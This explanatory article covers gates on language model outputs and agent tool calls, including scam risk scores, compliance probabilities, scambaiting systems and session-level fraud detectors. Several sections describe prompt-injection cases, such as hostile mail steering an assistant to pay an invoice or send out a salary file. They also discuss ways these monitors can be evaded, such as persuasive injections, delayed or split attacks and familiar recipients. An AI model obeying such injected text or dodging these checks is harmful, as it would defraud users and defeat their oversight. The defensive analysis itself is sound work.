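# Gating language model outputs with risk scores and sequence models

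## How a model's output can be gated

A gate is a component that allows, changes, restricts or blocks what a language model writes or does before it takes effect. Developers add gates because training is imperfect. For example, a model trained to refuse fraudulent requests will still sometimes go along with one. The policy is the set of rules that an output must obey. A gate acts on a number, which can be a risk score or a compliance probability. A risk score is a classifier's estimate of how likely a message, draft or action is to be a scam, a fraud or otherwise harmful. A compliance probability is an estimate of how likely a partial output is to obey the policy once it is complete.

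### One token at a time

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to "your" and "that". A program draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If "all" is added, the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

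The text so far is called the prefix. Each step of the loop takes the prefix and returns probabilities for only the next token, without working out how the text will end. This matters for gating because many rules concern the whole output. For example, whether a reply promises a payment may depend on its last three words.

An agent is a language model that can call other programs, such as a search engine, a calendar or a bank's payment system. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, this takes a small technical change, which adds the available actions to the set of tokens that the model can generate. A tool call, meaning a structured request to act outside the conversation, is therefore an ordinary string of tokens until another program carries it out.

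Suppose a small firm has an assistant of this kind, which reads the mail, drafts replies and can order bank transfers. Someone the firm has never dealt with writes to request 1,840 euros for a "directory listing", due today, and gives an account number. The firm's policy is that the assistant may not pay, or promise to pay, anyone the owner has not approved.

### Four places for a gate

A gate can act as early as the context, before the model generates any output. Suppose a message arrives from an unknown sender, with a deadline of today, about a service that nobody remembers ordering. A classifier will probably assign it a high risk score. The message might also contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in text that an agent reads and meant to make the agent act for someone other than its user. The gate can keep the message away from the model or let it through with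 a warning attached.

A gate can act on each token during generation. It changes the model's next-token probabilities before a token is sampled, so it can make a sentence such as "the payment will go out today" less likely by lowering the probability of each token that leads towards it. Such a gate needs access to the next-token probabilities, which a customer of a hosted model may not have in full.

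A gate on the finished text is applied to the complete reply before release, so it doesn't have to predict how the reply will continue. The drawback is that the model has already generated the whole reply. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that such a check can block a response but does not determine what the model should write instead.

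The last place for a gate is between a proposed action and its execution. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example in a coding agent, which Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates to 24 March 2026. One component scans the files, web pages and other content that the agent's tools return, and adds a warning if the content looks like an injection. A second component, itself a language model, checks proposed actions before they run, except for routine ones such as reading a file. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because a persuasive justification could sway the classifier, and removes the tool results because they can contain hostile text. In the invoice example, the classifier would receive the owner's instruction ("deal with this morning's mail") and a transfer order for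 1,840 euros, but not the invoice. It could still block the transfer, since an instruction to deal with the mail does not authorise a payment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the company had made the mode the default on most of its plans by August 2026.

Other vendors place their gates at similar points. Microsoft lists four for its Foundry platform: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool points are still in preview. OpenAI offers developers automatic checks on inputs, outputs and tools, and recommends pausing for human approval before sensitive steps such as cancellations or shell commands. The Agent Control Specification is finer-grained, with eight interception points, including the start and end of an agent's run. According to Microsoft, a rule at each point can allow, warn, deny or escalate. None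 of these lists includes a point between tokens, and token-level gates have so far appeared mostly in research papers.

A gate checks only the points where it is applied. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a developer sets a violence filter on an agent's input and output but not on its tool calls or tool responses. The tool calls are then not scanned for violence, even if the underlying model has its own filter, because the agent's settings replace the model's.

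### What the compliance probability measures

The risk score describes the situation, while the compliance probability describes the output and changes as the output grows. The two can therefore support different decisions about whether to let an output through. If the assistant politely refuses a swindler, the risk score is high because of the context, but the compliance probability is also high. A friendly question from a colleague has a low risk score, but the compliance probability is low too if the assistant is halfway through a reply that gives away the firm's bank password.

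Its definition is an average over everything that the model might still write. Let $x_{\le t}$ be the prefix after $t$ tokens and $x_{>t}$ one possible continuation. Then

$$C(x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}} P(\text{policy obeyed} \mid x_{\le t}, x_{>t}) \; p(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t}).$$

For each continuation, the first factor is the grade of the finished text and the second is the probability that the model writes that continuation. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, call this quantity the expected attribute probability and allow any grade between 0 and 1. Einbinder and colleagues call it the value function and use a grade of 0 (unsafe) or 1 (safe). In both versions, the quantity is the expected grade if the base model writes the rest of the text with no further intervention from the gate.

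Suppose the assistant has begun its reply to the stranger with "Thank you, the payment" and only three tokens can follow: "will" with probability 0.6, "needs" with 0.3 and "cannot" with 0.1. Most sentences that continue with "will" promise the money, so the compliance probability after "will" is 0.1. After "needs" (as in "needs the owner's approval") it is 0.9, and after "cannot" it is 0.95. The compliance probability of the prefix is the average of these three values, weighted by the token probabilities: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.425.

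By Bayes' rule, conditioning the model's distribution on the reply obeying the policy means multiplying each token's probability by its compliance probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. "Will" falls from 60% to 14%, "needs" rises from 30% to 64%, and "cannot" rises from 10% to 22%. A stricter gate could remove every token whose compliance probability is below a limit and keep the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens unchanged.

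In a real model, nobody can compute the sum exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only 20 tokens left to write, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> continuations. Most are gibberish with almost no probability, but summing over only the sensible ones is still infeasible, since two plausible choices at each of 100 steps give more than 10<sup>30</sup> replies. Researchers have found three ways around the problem.

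One way to gate a model's output is to train a classifier on prefixes. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) is an early example. It takes finished texts with known labels, cuts each one off at every possible point, and trains a small model to predict the final label from the fragment. This let the system plan ahead modestly. When a line of verse had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable, the system put in "pretty" first and saved "clear" for the end. Yang and Klein acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee the desired result, because the classifier only approximates the true probability and because, for speed, they considered only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

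Another way is to sample continuations. The program lets the model finish the text, say, 50 times, grades the 50 endings and averages the grades. This needs no training for each new rule, but it multiplies the computation at every step where the program samples. It also works badly for rare violations. If 1% of continuations break the policy, 50 samples will contain no violations about 60% of the time, and the estimate will then be a perfect 1.

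The remaining way is to replace the language model, only for looking ahead, with a model simple enough to make the sum easy. Weng and colleagues use a hidden Markov model fitted to imitate the language model. If the grading rule is also simple, they can compute the average exactly, but over the hidden Markov model's futures rather than the language model's. How much error this introduces depends on how good the imitation is.

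### Markov chains and hidden Markov models

A Markov chain is a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. For example, suppose a hot day is followed by another hot day with probability 0.6 and by a cold day with probability 0.4, and a cold day is followed by either with probability 0.5. A forecast for tomorrow then requires today's weather but not last week's.

In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the states can't be observed directly, but each one emits something observable. *Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses an exercise from Jason Eisner in which a climatologist in 2799 has lost one summer's weather records and has only a diary of how many ice creams Eisner ate each day. On a hot day he eats one, two or three with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4; on a cold day the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first day is hot with probability 0.8.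 Three sets of probabilities specify the model: the probability of starting in each state, of moving from one state to another, and of each state emitting each observation.

The diary provides a small example of how to calculate a compliance probability. Suppose the policy is "never three ice creams" and the first entry is "one". The probability of a hot first day with one ice cream is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and that of a cold first day with one is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the probability that the first day was hot is 0.16 / 0.26, or about 62%. Using the weather probabilities, the second day is hot with probability 0.56. The probability of complying with the policy is 60% on a hot day and 90% on a cold day, so the compliance probability for the second day is about 73%.

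For a longer future, the program repeats the same small calculation and passes the results along from day to day. Over 30 days there are more than a billion possible sequences of hot and cold, but the work grows only in proportion to the number of days, because all sequences that reach the same state on the same day share one running total. The algorithms that do this are called the forward and backward algorithms. In the language version, tokens replace ice creams, and there are many more hidden states, which need not have meanings a person could name. The drawback is that an HMM retains little about the prefix, since all of it has to fit into the probabilities for the current hidden state, whereas a large language model can draw on tens or hundreds of thousands of earlier tokens.

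### Thresholds and errors

A gate turns either number into a decision by comparing it with a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. The table below gives invented results for a classifier that has scored 1,000 incoming messages, 50 of them scams. Each row covers a range of scores, and the last four columns show what happens if the gate blocks every message that scores at or above the bottom of that range.

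| Score range | Messages | Scams among them | Scams missed | Harmless messages blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 40 | 14 | 16 | 36 | 49% | 68% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 80 | 8 | 8 | 108 | 28% | 84% |
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 850 | 8 | 0 | 950 | 5% | 100% |

A scam that passes the gate is a missed violation. A harmless message that the gate blocks is a false intervention. That term also covers changing an output that was already acceptable. Recall is the share of scams that the gate blocks, and precision is the share of blocked messages that are scams. At a threshold of 0.5, the gate blocks 70 messages, including 34 of the 50 scams, so recall is 34/50 and precision is 34/70. If the stranger's invoice scores 0.8, the gate blocks it at this threshold but would let it through at a threshold of 0.9.

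Precision also depends on how common scams are. If only 5 messages in 1,000 were scams and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, a threshold of 0.5 would still block about 38 harmless messages but catch only three or four scams, so precision would drop from 49% to about 8%. Precision measured on a test set that is half fraud is therefore a poor estimate of precision in an ordinary inbox.

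Anthropic's measurements of its action classifier show the trade-off between the two errors. A fast first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut that figure to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The last two figures come from only 52 recorded cases, so each case changes them by nearly two percentage points.

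The problem is worse for token-level gates, because they make many decisions for each output. If a gate wrongly interfered with 1% of tokens, independently of one another, it would disturb 87% of acceptable 200-token replies. Einbinder and colleagues therefore count errors per response, recording a false intervention if the gate would have removed even one token from a response that was going to end safely.

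In the first of two related senses, a score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about nine in ten messages with a score of 0.9 really are scams. The classifier in the table is not calibrated in this sense, since only two thirds of the messages in its top range are scams. It still ranks messages sensibly, which is enough for a gate that only compares scores with a threshold. A gate that multiplies the score by another probability needs calibrated scores, because a score that is too high makes the product too high.

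In the second meaning, calibration is the procedure that sets a threshold to reach a chosen error rate. An operator who will accept losing about 1% of harmless messages can choose 0.9 from the table, which blocks 10 out of 950. Einbinder and colleagues do the same for a token-level gate, using safe responses held out of training to choose a threshold at which the gate disturbs no more than a given share of them. The method does not require accurate compliance estimates, but it does require later prompts to resemble those used for the calibration set.

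## A scam score that decides when and how an assistant replies

Scambaiting, or keeping a swindler talking to waste their time and learn their methods, used to be done manually. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2025) set out to automate it in *Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting*. Their system reads a text chat as it happens and gives it a risk score. If the score passes a threshold and the user agrees, a language model takes over the chat and replies to the suspected scammer while posing as the victim. This first gate decides when the assistant replies, and a second chooses which of several drafts it sends.

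### Scoring the conversation

A classifier gives each of the suspect's messages a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The system then combines the scores in one of two ways. It can add them up, or it can take an exponentially weighted average:

$$e_1 = s_1, \qquad e_t = \phi\, s_t + (1-\phi)\, e_{t-1}, \qquad \phi = \frac{2}{T+1},$$

where $T$ is the number of messages so far. Suppose the suspect sends a greeting that scores 0.1, a question about the user's bank that scores 0.2 and a demand for gift cards that scores 0.9. The sum is 1.2. With three messages the smoothing factor $\phi$ is 0.5, so the average goes from 0.1 to 0.15 and then to 0.525.

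The sum grows with the length of the chat, even if nothing suspicious happens. Seven messages that score 0.1 each add up to 0.7, the threshold Hossain and colleagues use. The average would stay at 0.1, but it reacts slowly in long chats because $\phi$ shrinks as messages accumulate. If 19 messages score 0.1 and the twentieth scores 0.9, the average only rises to about 0.18. In a chat of that length, the first message has a weight of 15% and the latest less than 10%, even though the formula is meant to favour recent messages.

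A third score comes from running the classifier on the whole conversation, including the user's side. This can help separate a real scam from a harmless message that looks bad on its own. The final score adds this third score to either the sum or the average. In the gift card example, the sum passes 0.7 without the third score, while the average passes only if the third score is a little over 0.175. The paper gives no results comparing the two versions, so it is unclear which works better.

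Three thresholds control what happens next. The system flags the conversation when the score exceeds the first, $\theta_1$. The system keeps scoring after the assistant takes over, and if the score falls below the second, $\theta_2$, or exceeds $\theta_1$, it asks the user whether to stop, continue or report. Hossain and colleagues set both to 0.7. Taken literally, the system would ask the user after practically every turn, since almost any score is above or below 0.7. The third threshold, $\delta$, is 0.4 and applies to the assistant's drafts.

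### Choosing among five drafts

At each turn the model writes five complete drafts. A fine-tuned language model rates each one for engagement $E$, meaning how likely the scammer is to keep replying, and for harm $H$, meaning the risk that the draft reveals personal data or endangers the victim. Both ratings run from 0 to 1. The system discards every draft with $H$ above $\delta$ and sends the remaining draft with the highest utility:

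$$f = \alpha \ln(1+E) - \gamma H^2.$$

The logarithm gives diminishing returns to engagement, and the square makes the penalty rise faster as harm increases. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between engagement and harm. For example, suppose one draft has engagement 0.9 and harm 0.3, and another has engagement 0.6 and harm 0.1. If both weights are 1, the first draft scores higher, at 0.55 to 0.46. If $\gamma$ is raised to 3, the second scores higher, at 0.44 to 0.37.

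The base of the logarithm can also change which draft wins. Hossain and colleagues use the natural logarithm in their worked examples but base 10 in the search they used to choose $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. In base 10 with both weights at 1, the second draft would narrowly win.

With the chosen weights, the threshold is the main safeguard against harmful replies. Among drafts that pass it, harm can lower utility by at most 0.16, while engagement can raise it by up to 1.39. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant offers to resend part of a bank account number, with engagement 0.9 and harm 0.5. This draft's utility would be 1.03, compared with 0.18 for a safe but dull "Hmm, not sure", so only the threshold prevents the assistant from choosing it.

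Hossain and colleagues describe the threshold as adaptive, so that at least one draft always gets through and the conversation doesn't stall. If all five drafts are harmful, such a rule has to relax the limit, even though sending nothing would be safer.

The language model assigned the harm scores, and no human annotators checked them. It scored social security numbers, credit card data and bank details at about 0.8 to 1.0, and state names and callback numbers at about 0.4 to 0.6. This ranking is sensible, but it does not show how often the model misses a disclosure.

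The paper also states as a theorem that the probability of further scam behaviour is proportional to $1/f$. This is an assumption that no experiment tests, and it cannot hold in general because $f$ can be zero or negative.

### How well the classifiers detect scams

Language models generated all the conversations in the four datasets for the detection tests. Three of the datasets each contain 1,600 phone calls, half of which are scams about refunds, rewards, technical support or social security numbers. The harmless calls include deliveries, insurance calls and wrong numbers. The recordings and emails from real scams appear only in the tests of the assistant's replies.

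Small recurrent networks, which read a text in order and keep a running summary, did best. Hossain and colleagues trained two types, and both had F1 scores of at least 0.989 on every dataset (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Both types flagged between 0% and 1.75% of harmless conversations.

The guard models did much worse. These are larger language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned four of them to detect scams and write the replies. The first two columns of figures below are from one of the synthetic phone call datasets, and the last two are from replies to recorded conversations with real scammers.

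| Fine-tuned model | Harmless conversations flagged | Scams missed | Mean engagement of replies | Mean personal-data risk of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 73% | 24% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73% | 0% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 6% | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| MD-Judge | 20% | 15% | 0.79 | 0.57 |

MD-Judge was the best detector of the four overall, but its false positive rate varied from 0% to 31.5% across the datasets. Llama Guard 2 was perfect on one dataset and flagged 70% to 84% of harmless conversations on the other three. These uneven results suggest that the scores depend heavily on how each dataset was made. The fine-tuning data may also be partly responsible. GPT-4o generated it from a prompt that lists deliveries, insurance, appointments and wrong numbers as types of scam, which are also the topics of the harmless test calls.

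Some of the published figures cannot be right. BERT-Base, an older language model, has a reported F1 of 0.98 and a false negative rate of 0.124 on the dataset in the table above. Missing 12.4% of scams means a recall of 0.876, so the F1 could not exceed 0.934 even with perfect precision. The other BERT-type models have the same problem in nearly every row. A misplaced decimal point is a plausible cause, because error rates a tenth as large would give BERT-Base an F1 of about 0.98. The figures for the recurrent networks and MD-Judge are internally consistent.

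Even the valid figures are a poor guide to live use. The classifiers received complete conversations, whereas a gate has to act before the scammer has finished. Real chats also contain far fewer scams than the test data. If 5 of every 1,000 conversations were scams and MD-Judge kept the error rates in the table, it would flag about 203 harmless conversations and four scams. Asking for consent is essential because the system then impersonates the user. Hossain and colleagues later changed the system to score both participants and act only against the riskier one, which they say brought the false positive rate below 20%.

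### How good and how safe the replies are

Hossain and colleagues removed every reply that scored above 0.4 for harm before measuring quality. The quality figures therefore describe only the replies that passed the gate, and don't show how often the model wrote something dangerous. The engagement score of about 0.80 in the paper's abstract comes from a separate model that predicts which replies people would prefer. It is the result on the highest-scoring of four datasets, and the scores on the other three were between 0.28 and 0.36.

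In the human study, three annotators rated replies in 100 recorded conversations without knowing which model had written them. On a scale of 1 to 5, MD-Judge scored 4.31 for realism and 4.05 for engagement, compared with 3.92 and 3.31 for Llama Guard 3. The annotators judged 96% of MD-Judge's replies safe, compared with 92% for Llama Guard 3. If 4% of replies are unsafe and the errors are independent, a conversation with nine replies has a 31% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. Both models were fine-tuned in the same project, so the study does not compare the system with any outside alternative. The paper also does not report how closely the annotators agreed.

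The last two columns of the table show a trade-off between keeping a scammer interested and protecting personal data. The original Llama Guard revealed little but was dull, while Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge were engaging and took greater risks with personal data. However, Llama Guard 3 was nearly as engaging as Llama Guard 2 at less than half the risk, so the trade-off is not fixed. Hossain and colleagues say they counted only turns within the safety limit of 0.4, yet the mean personal-data risk is 0.81 for one model and 0.57 for another. Either the means include replies that the gate should have discarded, or the two scores measure different things.

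Another experiment tested federated learning, in which each user's device trains on its own conversations and sends only changes in the model's weights to a central server. With ten simulated devices, engagement stayed close to 0.80 and personal-data risk below 0.009 over 30 rounds of training. The engagement score in this test came from a formula that rewards varied vocabulary, moderate length and question marks, so it is not comparable with the human ratings.

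In all of these tests the scammer's messages were already written, so no scammer could lose interest or become suspicious. The tests therefore cannot show how much of a scammer's time the system would waste. One of the recorded datasets comes from a more direct test by Bajaj and Edwards, whose program wrote to 819 verified scammer addresses over four weeks in 2023 and received replies from 286 scammers. *Send to which account?* (2025) reports what it describes as the first evaluation of a large-scale, real-world scambaiting deployment.

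### When the scam is in the model's own output

A risk score for incoming messages cannot help if the request is honest and the scam is in the model's answer. In November 2024 a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency tokens from pump.fun, a legitimate trading platform. The platform had no official interface for such scripts, but scammers had published documentation for a fake one on popular developer sites. ChatGPT wrote code that sent the private key of the user's wallet to the scammers' address. The user ran the code and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes.

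In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) measured how often models write code of this kind. They collected 28,570 scam pages that were still online and had language models turn the text of each page into programming requests that the page might answer. They then gave about 265,000 of these requests to four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and checked every web address in the resulting code with three detection services. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one service flagged as malicious. The rate for ordinary programming requests is probably lower, since all of these requests came from scam pages and some named the scam site.

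Chen and colleagues made a harder test from 1,377 requests on which all four models had failed. Three of the researchers had checked that each was something a developer might reasonably ask. They tested seven models released in 2025, and the share of requests that led to malicious code ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for DeepSeek V3.1, with GPT-5 at 22.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 34.3%. Gemini's lower rate came largely from its content filter, which blocked 40% of the requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 was not statistically significant.

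These percentages come from a stress test and do not estimate how often the problem occurs in normal use. They may also not hold for models released since 2025. The rate can change even for a single model. GPT-4o failed on all 1,377 requests when Chen and colleagues selected them, but on only 50% when they retested it in November 2025. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Some of the drop could also be a selection effect, because a set of requests chosen for the model's failures will usually include a few that it failed by chance.

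General safety filters missed nearly all of the malicious code. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of it, and Llama Guard 3, without the scam training described above, flagged 8.4%. They probably missed it because the code looks normal and the harm depends on who controls one web address. Telling GPT-4o to search the web and check its own addresses reduced its rate from 50% to 29%.

Chen and colleagues recommend a narrower gate that would extract every address from the finished code and check it against databases of known scams before the user receives the code. They knew of no production model that did this. An agent could run the same check before executing the code. A single blocklist would not be enough. When the request did not mention a scam site, the models' code contained 1,853 malicious domains, and the researchers' two initial databases lacked 1,105 of them. New scam sites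 can also operate for some time before any service lists them.

### The limits of choosing among drafts

The address check and the reply rule both run only on finished text. The address check can only release or block a single answer, while the reply rule selects from five drafts. How much this helps depends on how often the model writes an acceptable draft. In the earlier invoice example, the compliance probability after "Thank you, the payment" was 0.425, so five independent drafts from that point would all break the policy only about 6% of the time. After the next token, "will", the compliance probability was 0.1, and all five drafts would fail 59% of the time. Reducing that failure rate below 10% would require generating 22 complete replies.

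Extra drafts also give the harm classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly passes 5% of harmful drafts and all five drafts are harmful, at least one will get through 23% of the time.

Selection also doesn't change how the model writes. If a draft is good except for a last sentence that promises payment today, the system can only send the whole draft or none of it.

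## Risk scores that decide whether an agent's tool call runs

An agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable, for example by opening a salary file and then emailing it to a stranger. Either tool call could be routine on its own, so a gate that checks one message or one call at a time may let both through. Payment companies face a similar problem with stolen cards, so they judge each transaction partly by the ones before it. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. Its gate scores the whole session so far, after the agent proposes a tool call and before another program runs it.

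### Scoring the session so far

The risk score at turn $t$ is

$$r_t = f(g(S_{1:t})),$$

where $S_{1:t}$ is the record of inputs and actions up to that turn, $g$ turns the record into 42 numbers called features, and $f$ is a classifier that turns the features into a probability.

| Group | Features | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 11 | Length, suspicious keywords, attempts to override earlier instructions |
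| Session | 8 | Retries, refused actions, drift in topic, variety of tools, recent contact with untrusted content |
| Tool | 6 | Which of five tools the agent wants to use, and whether it suits the request |
| Context | 6 | Presence of outside content or sensitive resources, and risky actions that follow outside content |
| Fraud | 11 | Accumulated risk, bursts of risky calls, new recipients and file paths, turns between a sensitive read and an external send |

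The classifier, XGBoost, is a set of 180 decision trees, each of which applies at most four tests in sequence. Training adds the trees one at a time, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Because a tree can apply several tests in sequence, it can respond to a combination, such as a new recipient soon after a sensitive read, even if each part is common by itself.

The gate compares the risk score $r_t$ with a lower threshold, $\tau_1$, and an upper threshold, $\tau_2$. It allows the call if $r_t$ is below $\tau_1$ and blocks it if $r_t$ is at or above $\tau_2$. For scores in between, it restricts the agent and can disable powerful tools, ask the user to confirm or pass the case to a stricter check.

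Suppose the small firm's assistant has read a hostile message and now proposes to open the salary file. The tool features record a file read, and a context feature records that the file is sensitive. The running total of tool risk goes up. If file reads count as high-risk, the burst score, which is the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool, also goes up. The file path counts as new if it never appeared in the harmless training sessions. These signals don't prove an attack, since the owner may want a summary of the salaries. At a moderate score, the system would allow the read or ask for confirmation.

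On the next turn, the assistant proposes to email the file to an address outside the firm. The recipient is new, the total risk goes up again, and the external send comes one turn after the sensitive read. The classifier can now give a score high enough to block the email, even if its text is a polite covering note. Nothing has left the firm yet, so it doesn't matter that the gate allowed the read.

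For training, Yu and colleagues label every prefix of a session as adversarial if the session ends in an unsafe action. The score therefore estimates the probability that the session will end unsafely, which is roughly one minus a compliance probability. A Markov chain fitted to an agent's past runs can also estimate this risk. These labels also make the test demanding. If an attack begins with two ordinary web searches, failing to flag them counts as two misses for the detector, although nothing suspicious has happened yet.

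### Results on attacks made from templates

Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 synthetic sessions from templates and held out 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks. The test sessions gave about 6,000 prefixes. The attacks followed four patterns:

- a sensitive read followed by an email to an outsider;
- the same sequence after some harmless web fetches;
- a steady climb from low-risk to high-risk tools;
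- several sensitive reads in a row followed by one send.

Two of the rival detectors used a language model, Qwen3-4B, to turn text into numbers for a classifier.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attack sessions stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 1.00 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Language model, current turn only | 1.00 | 0.15 | 15% | 43 ms |
| Language model, last three turns | 0.99 | 0.55 | 77% | 43 ms |
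| Yu and colleagues' 42 features | 0.90 | 0.66 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

Recall can be 0.66 even when 92% of attacks are stopped, because recall is measured per prefix and one alarm before the harmful step is enough to stop a session. The difference is even larger for the keyword filter, which flags only a quarter of the attack prefixes but stops 68% of attacks.

The classifier is faster, even though Yu and colleagues ran it on one processor thread and the language model on a graphics card. But the advantage is probably minor for a single agent, because they estimate that even 43 ms is only a little over 5% of the time budget for the agent's own model to plan a step.

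They also retrained the detector on subsets of the features. The fraud group alone reached an F1 of 0.76 and stopped 87% of attacks, and the session group alone did almost as well, at 0.74 and 86%. The tool group alone had an F1 of zero. When they removed one group at a time, losing the fraud features reduced the share of attacks stopped the most, from 94% to 76%. The paper says that losing them also reduced F1 the most, from 0.81 to 0.68, but its own figures show a larger drop, to 0.65, without the session features.

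In these tests, the full detector has an F1 of 0.81 and stops 94% of attacks, but in the main comparison it scores 0.76 and stops 92%. The paper does not explain the difference. Since the same detector's F1 can vary by 0.05, smaller gaps between feature groups mean little, such as the slight improvement to 0.82 when Yu and colleagues removed the context features.

The larger problem is that the classifier's designers built its features around the attacks. One feature measures the distance between a sensitive read and an external send, the two steps in the first attack pattern. Another marks steadily rising risk, which is the third pattern, and the burst score matches the fourth. The results therefore show that the classifier can recognise patterns its designers already had in mind. The tests do not show what would happen if an attacker waited, split the work across sessions or sent the file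 to a familiar address. Harmless sessions from templates are also likely to be tidier than real work, where people often email someone new about a document they have just opened.

### How many alarms would be real

Yu and colleagues do not report how often the detector flags harmless prefixes, but the rate follows from its precision, its recall and the mix of the test data. If half of the 6,000 prefixes came from attacks, a recall of 0.66 means the detector correctly flagged 0.66 × 3,000 = 1,980 of them. With a precision of 0.90, these were 90% of all alarms. The other 220 alarms were false, which is about 7% of the 3,000 harmless prefixes.

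If only one prefix in 1,000 comes from an attack, 100 out of 100,000 are adversarial, and the detector flags 66 of them. It also flags about 7,300 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.07%, roughly a hundred times lower.

The 7% false alarm rate depends on the assumed mix and could be too low. If the four attack patterns were equally common and every turn counted as a prefix, attacks would supply about 3,900 of the 6,000 prefixes, and the false alarm rate would be nearly 14%. Even at 7% per check, a harmless task with 20 tool calls would have more than a three in four chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

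The same calculation changes the comparison with the language model that read three turns. That model's precision of 0.99 implies a false alarm rate of about 0.6%, so with one attack in 1,000, about 9% of its alarms would be real. This figure is rough because it is sensitive to rounding in the precision. The model misses more attacks, but a person reviewing its alarms would waste much less time. To show which detector is better, Yu and colleagues would need to compare them at the same low false alarm rate.

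Other risk evaluators for agents have higher false alarm rates. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading text that may contain injections. The seven flagged between 37% and 90% of harmless cases. The paper's own method had the lowest rate and missed 4% of risky cases, but if one case in 1,000 were an attack, only about one in 400 of its alarms would be real.

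One response is to limit what the score decides. In *NEXUS* (2026), fixed rules detect problems, and the score is used only when exactly one critical rule fires, to determine whether the gate blocks the action or asks the user. The score comes from nine features of the agent's plan, including whether any step is irreversible, involves sensitive data or deletes something. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, reduced the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. Using the score this way raised the share of cases that got the right response by 27 percentage points, but the test set had only about 64 synthetic cases. The calibration would also fail if attacks were much rarer in deployment than in the data used to fit the curve.

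### Scoring the consequences of an action

A gate should account for both the probability of an attack and the harm it would cause. A 1% chance of malice hardly matters for a calendar lookup, but for a transfer of 1,840 euros, a 1% chance of fraud is an expected loss of 18.40 euros, which may be worth a few seconds of the owner's time.

In *SIEVE* (2025, revised in 2026), Liang, Hu and colleagues include a fixed score for the consequences of each tool in a gate against prompt injection. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls. The graph also records where each argument should come from, such as the request itself or a particular field in an earlier result. If a proposed call matches the graph and every argument checks out, it runs without further review. For any other call, SIEVE calculates an alignment score:

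$$S_{\text{align}} = 0.1\,S_{\text{sem}} + 0.7\,S_{\text{causal}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{prov}} + 0.1\,(1 - S_{\text{risk}}).$$

A high alignment score means the call looks safe, the reverse of a risk score. $S_{\text{sem}}$ measures how similar the agent's stated reason is to the user's request. $S_{\text{causal}}$ is a language model's rating of whether the call is necessary for the task. $S_{\text{prov}}$ is the reliability of the source behind the call, and the experiments used a fixed value for it. $S_{\text{risk}}$ comes from a table that gives 0.1 to reading a file, 0.5 to sending an email, 0.7 to sharing a file, 0.9 to deleting a file and 1.0 to sending money. SIEVE approves calls with an alignment score of 0.8 or more, blocks those at 0.5 or below and asks the user about the rest.

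Suppose the owner tells the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, and the assistant proposes to pay the stranger's invoice. If similarity is 0.7, necessity 0.5 and reliability 0.5, the transfer scores 0.07 + 0.35 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.47, and SIEVE blocks it. With the same three values, an email to the stranger would score 0.52, and SIEVE would prompt the owner.

The consequence score changes the outcome here only because the case is close to a threshold. Replacing a file read with a bank transfer lowers the total by 0.09, while a change of 0.1 in the language model's rating moves it by 0.07. If a persuasive injection raised that rating to 1, the transfer would score 0.82 and run without confirmation. A gate based on expected loss would multiply the probability of harm by the size of the harm, so actions that could do more damage would need much stronger evidence. That would require a calibrated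 probability, and Liang and colleagues say their score is not one.

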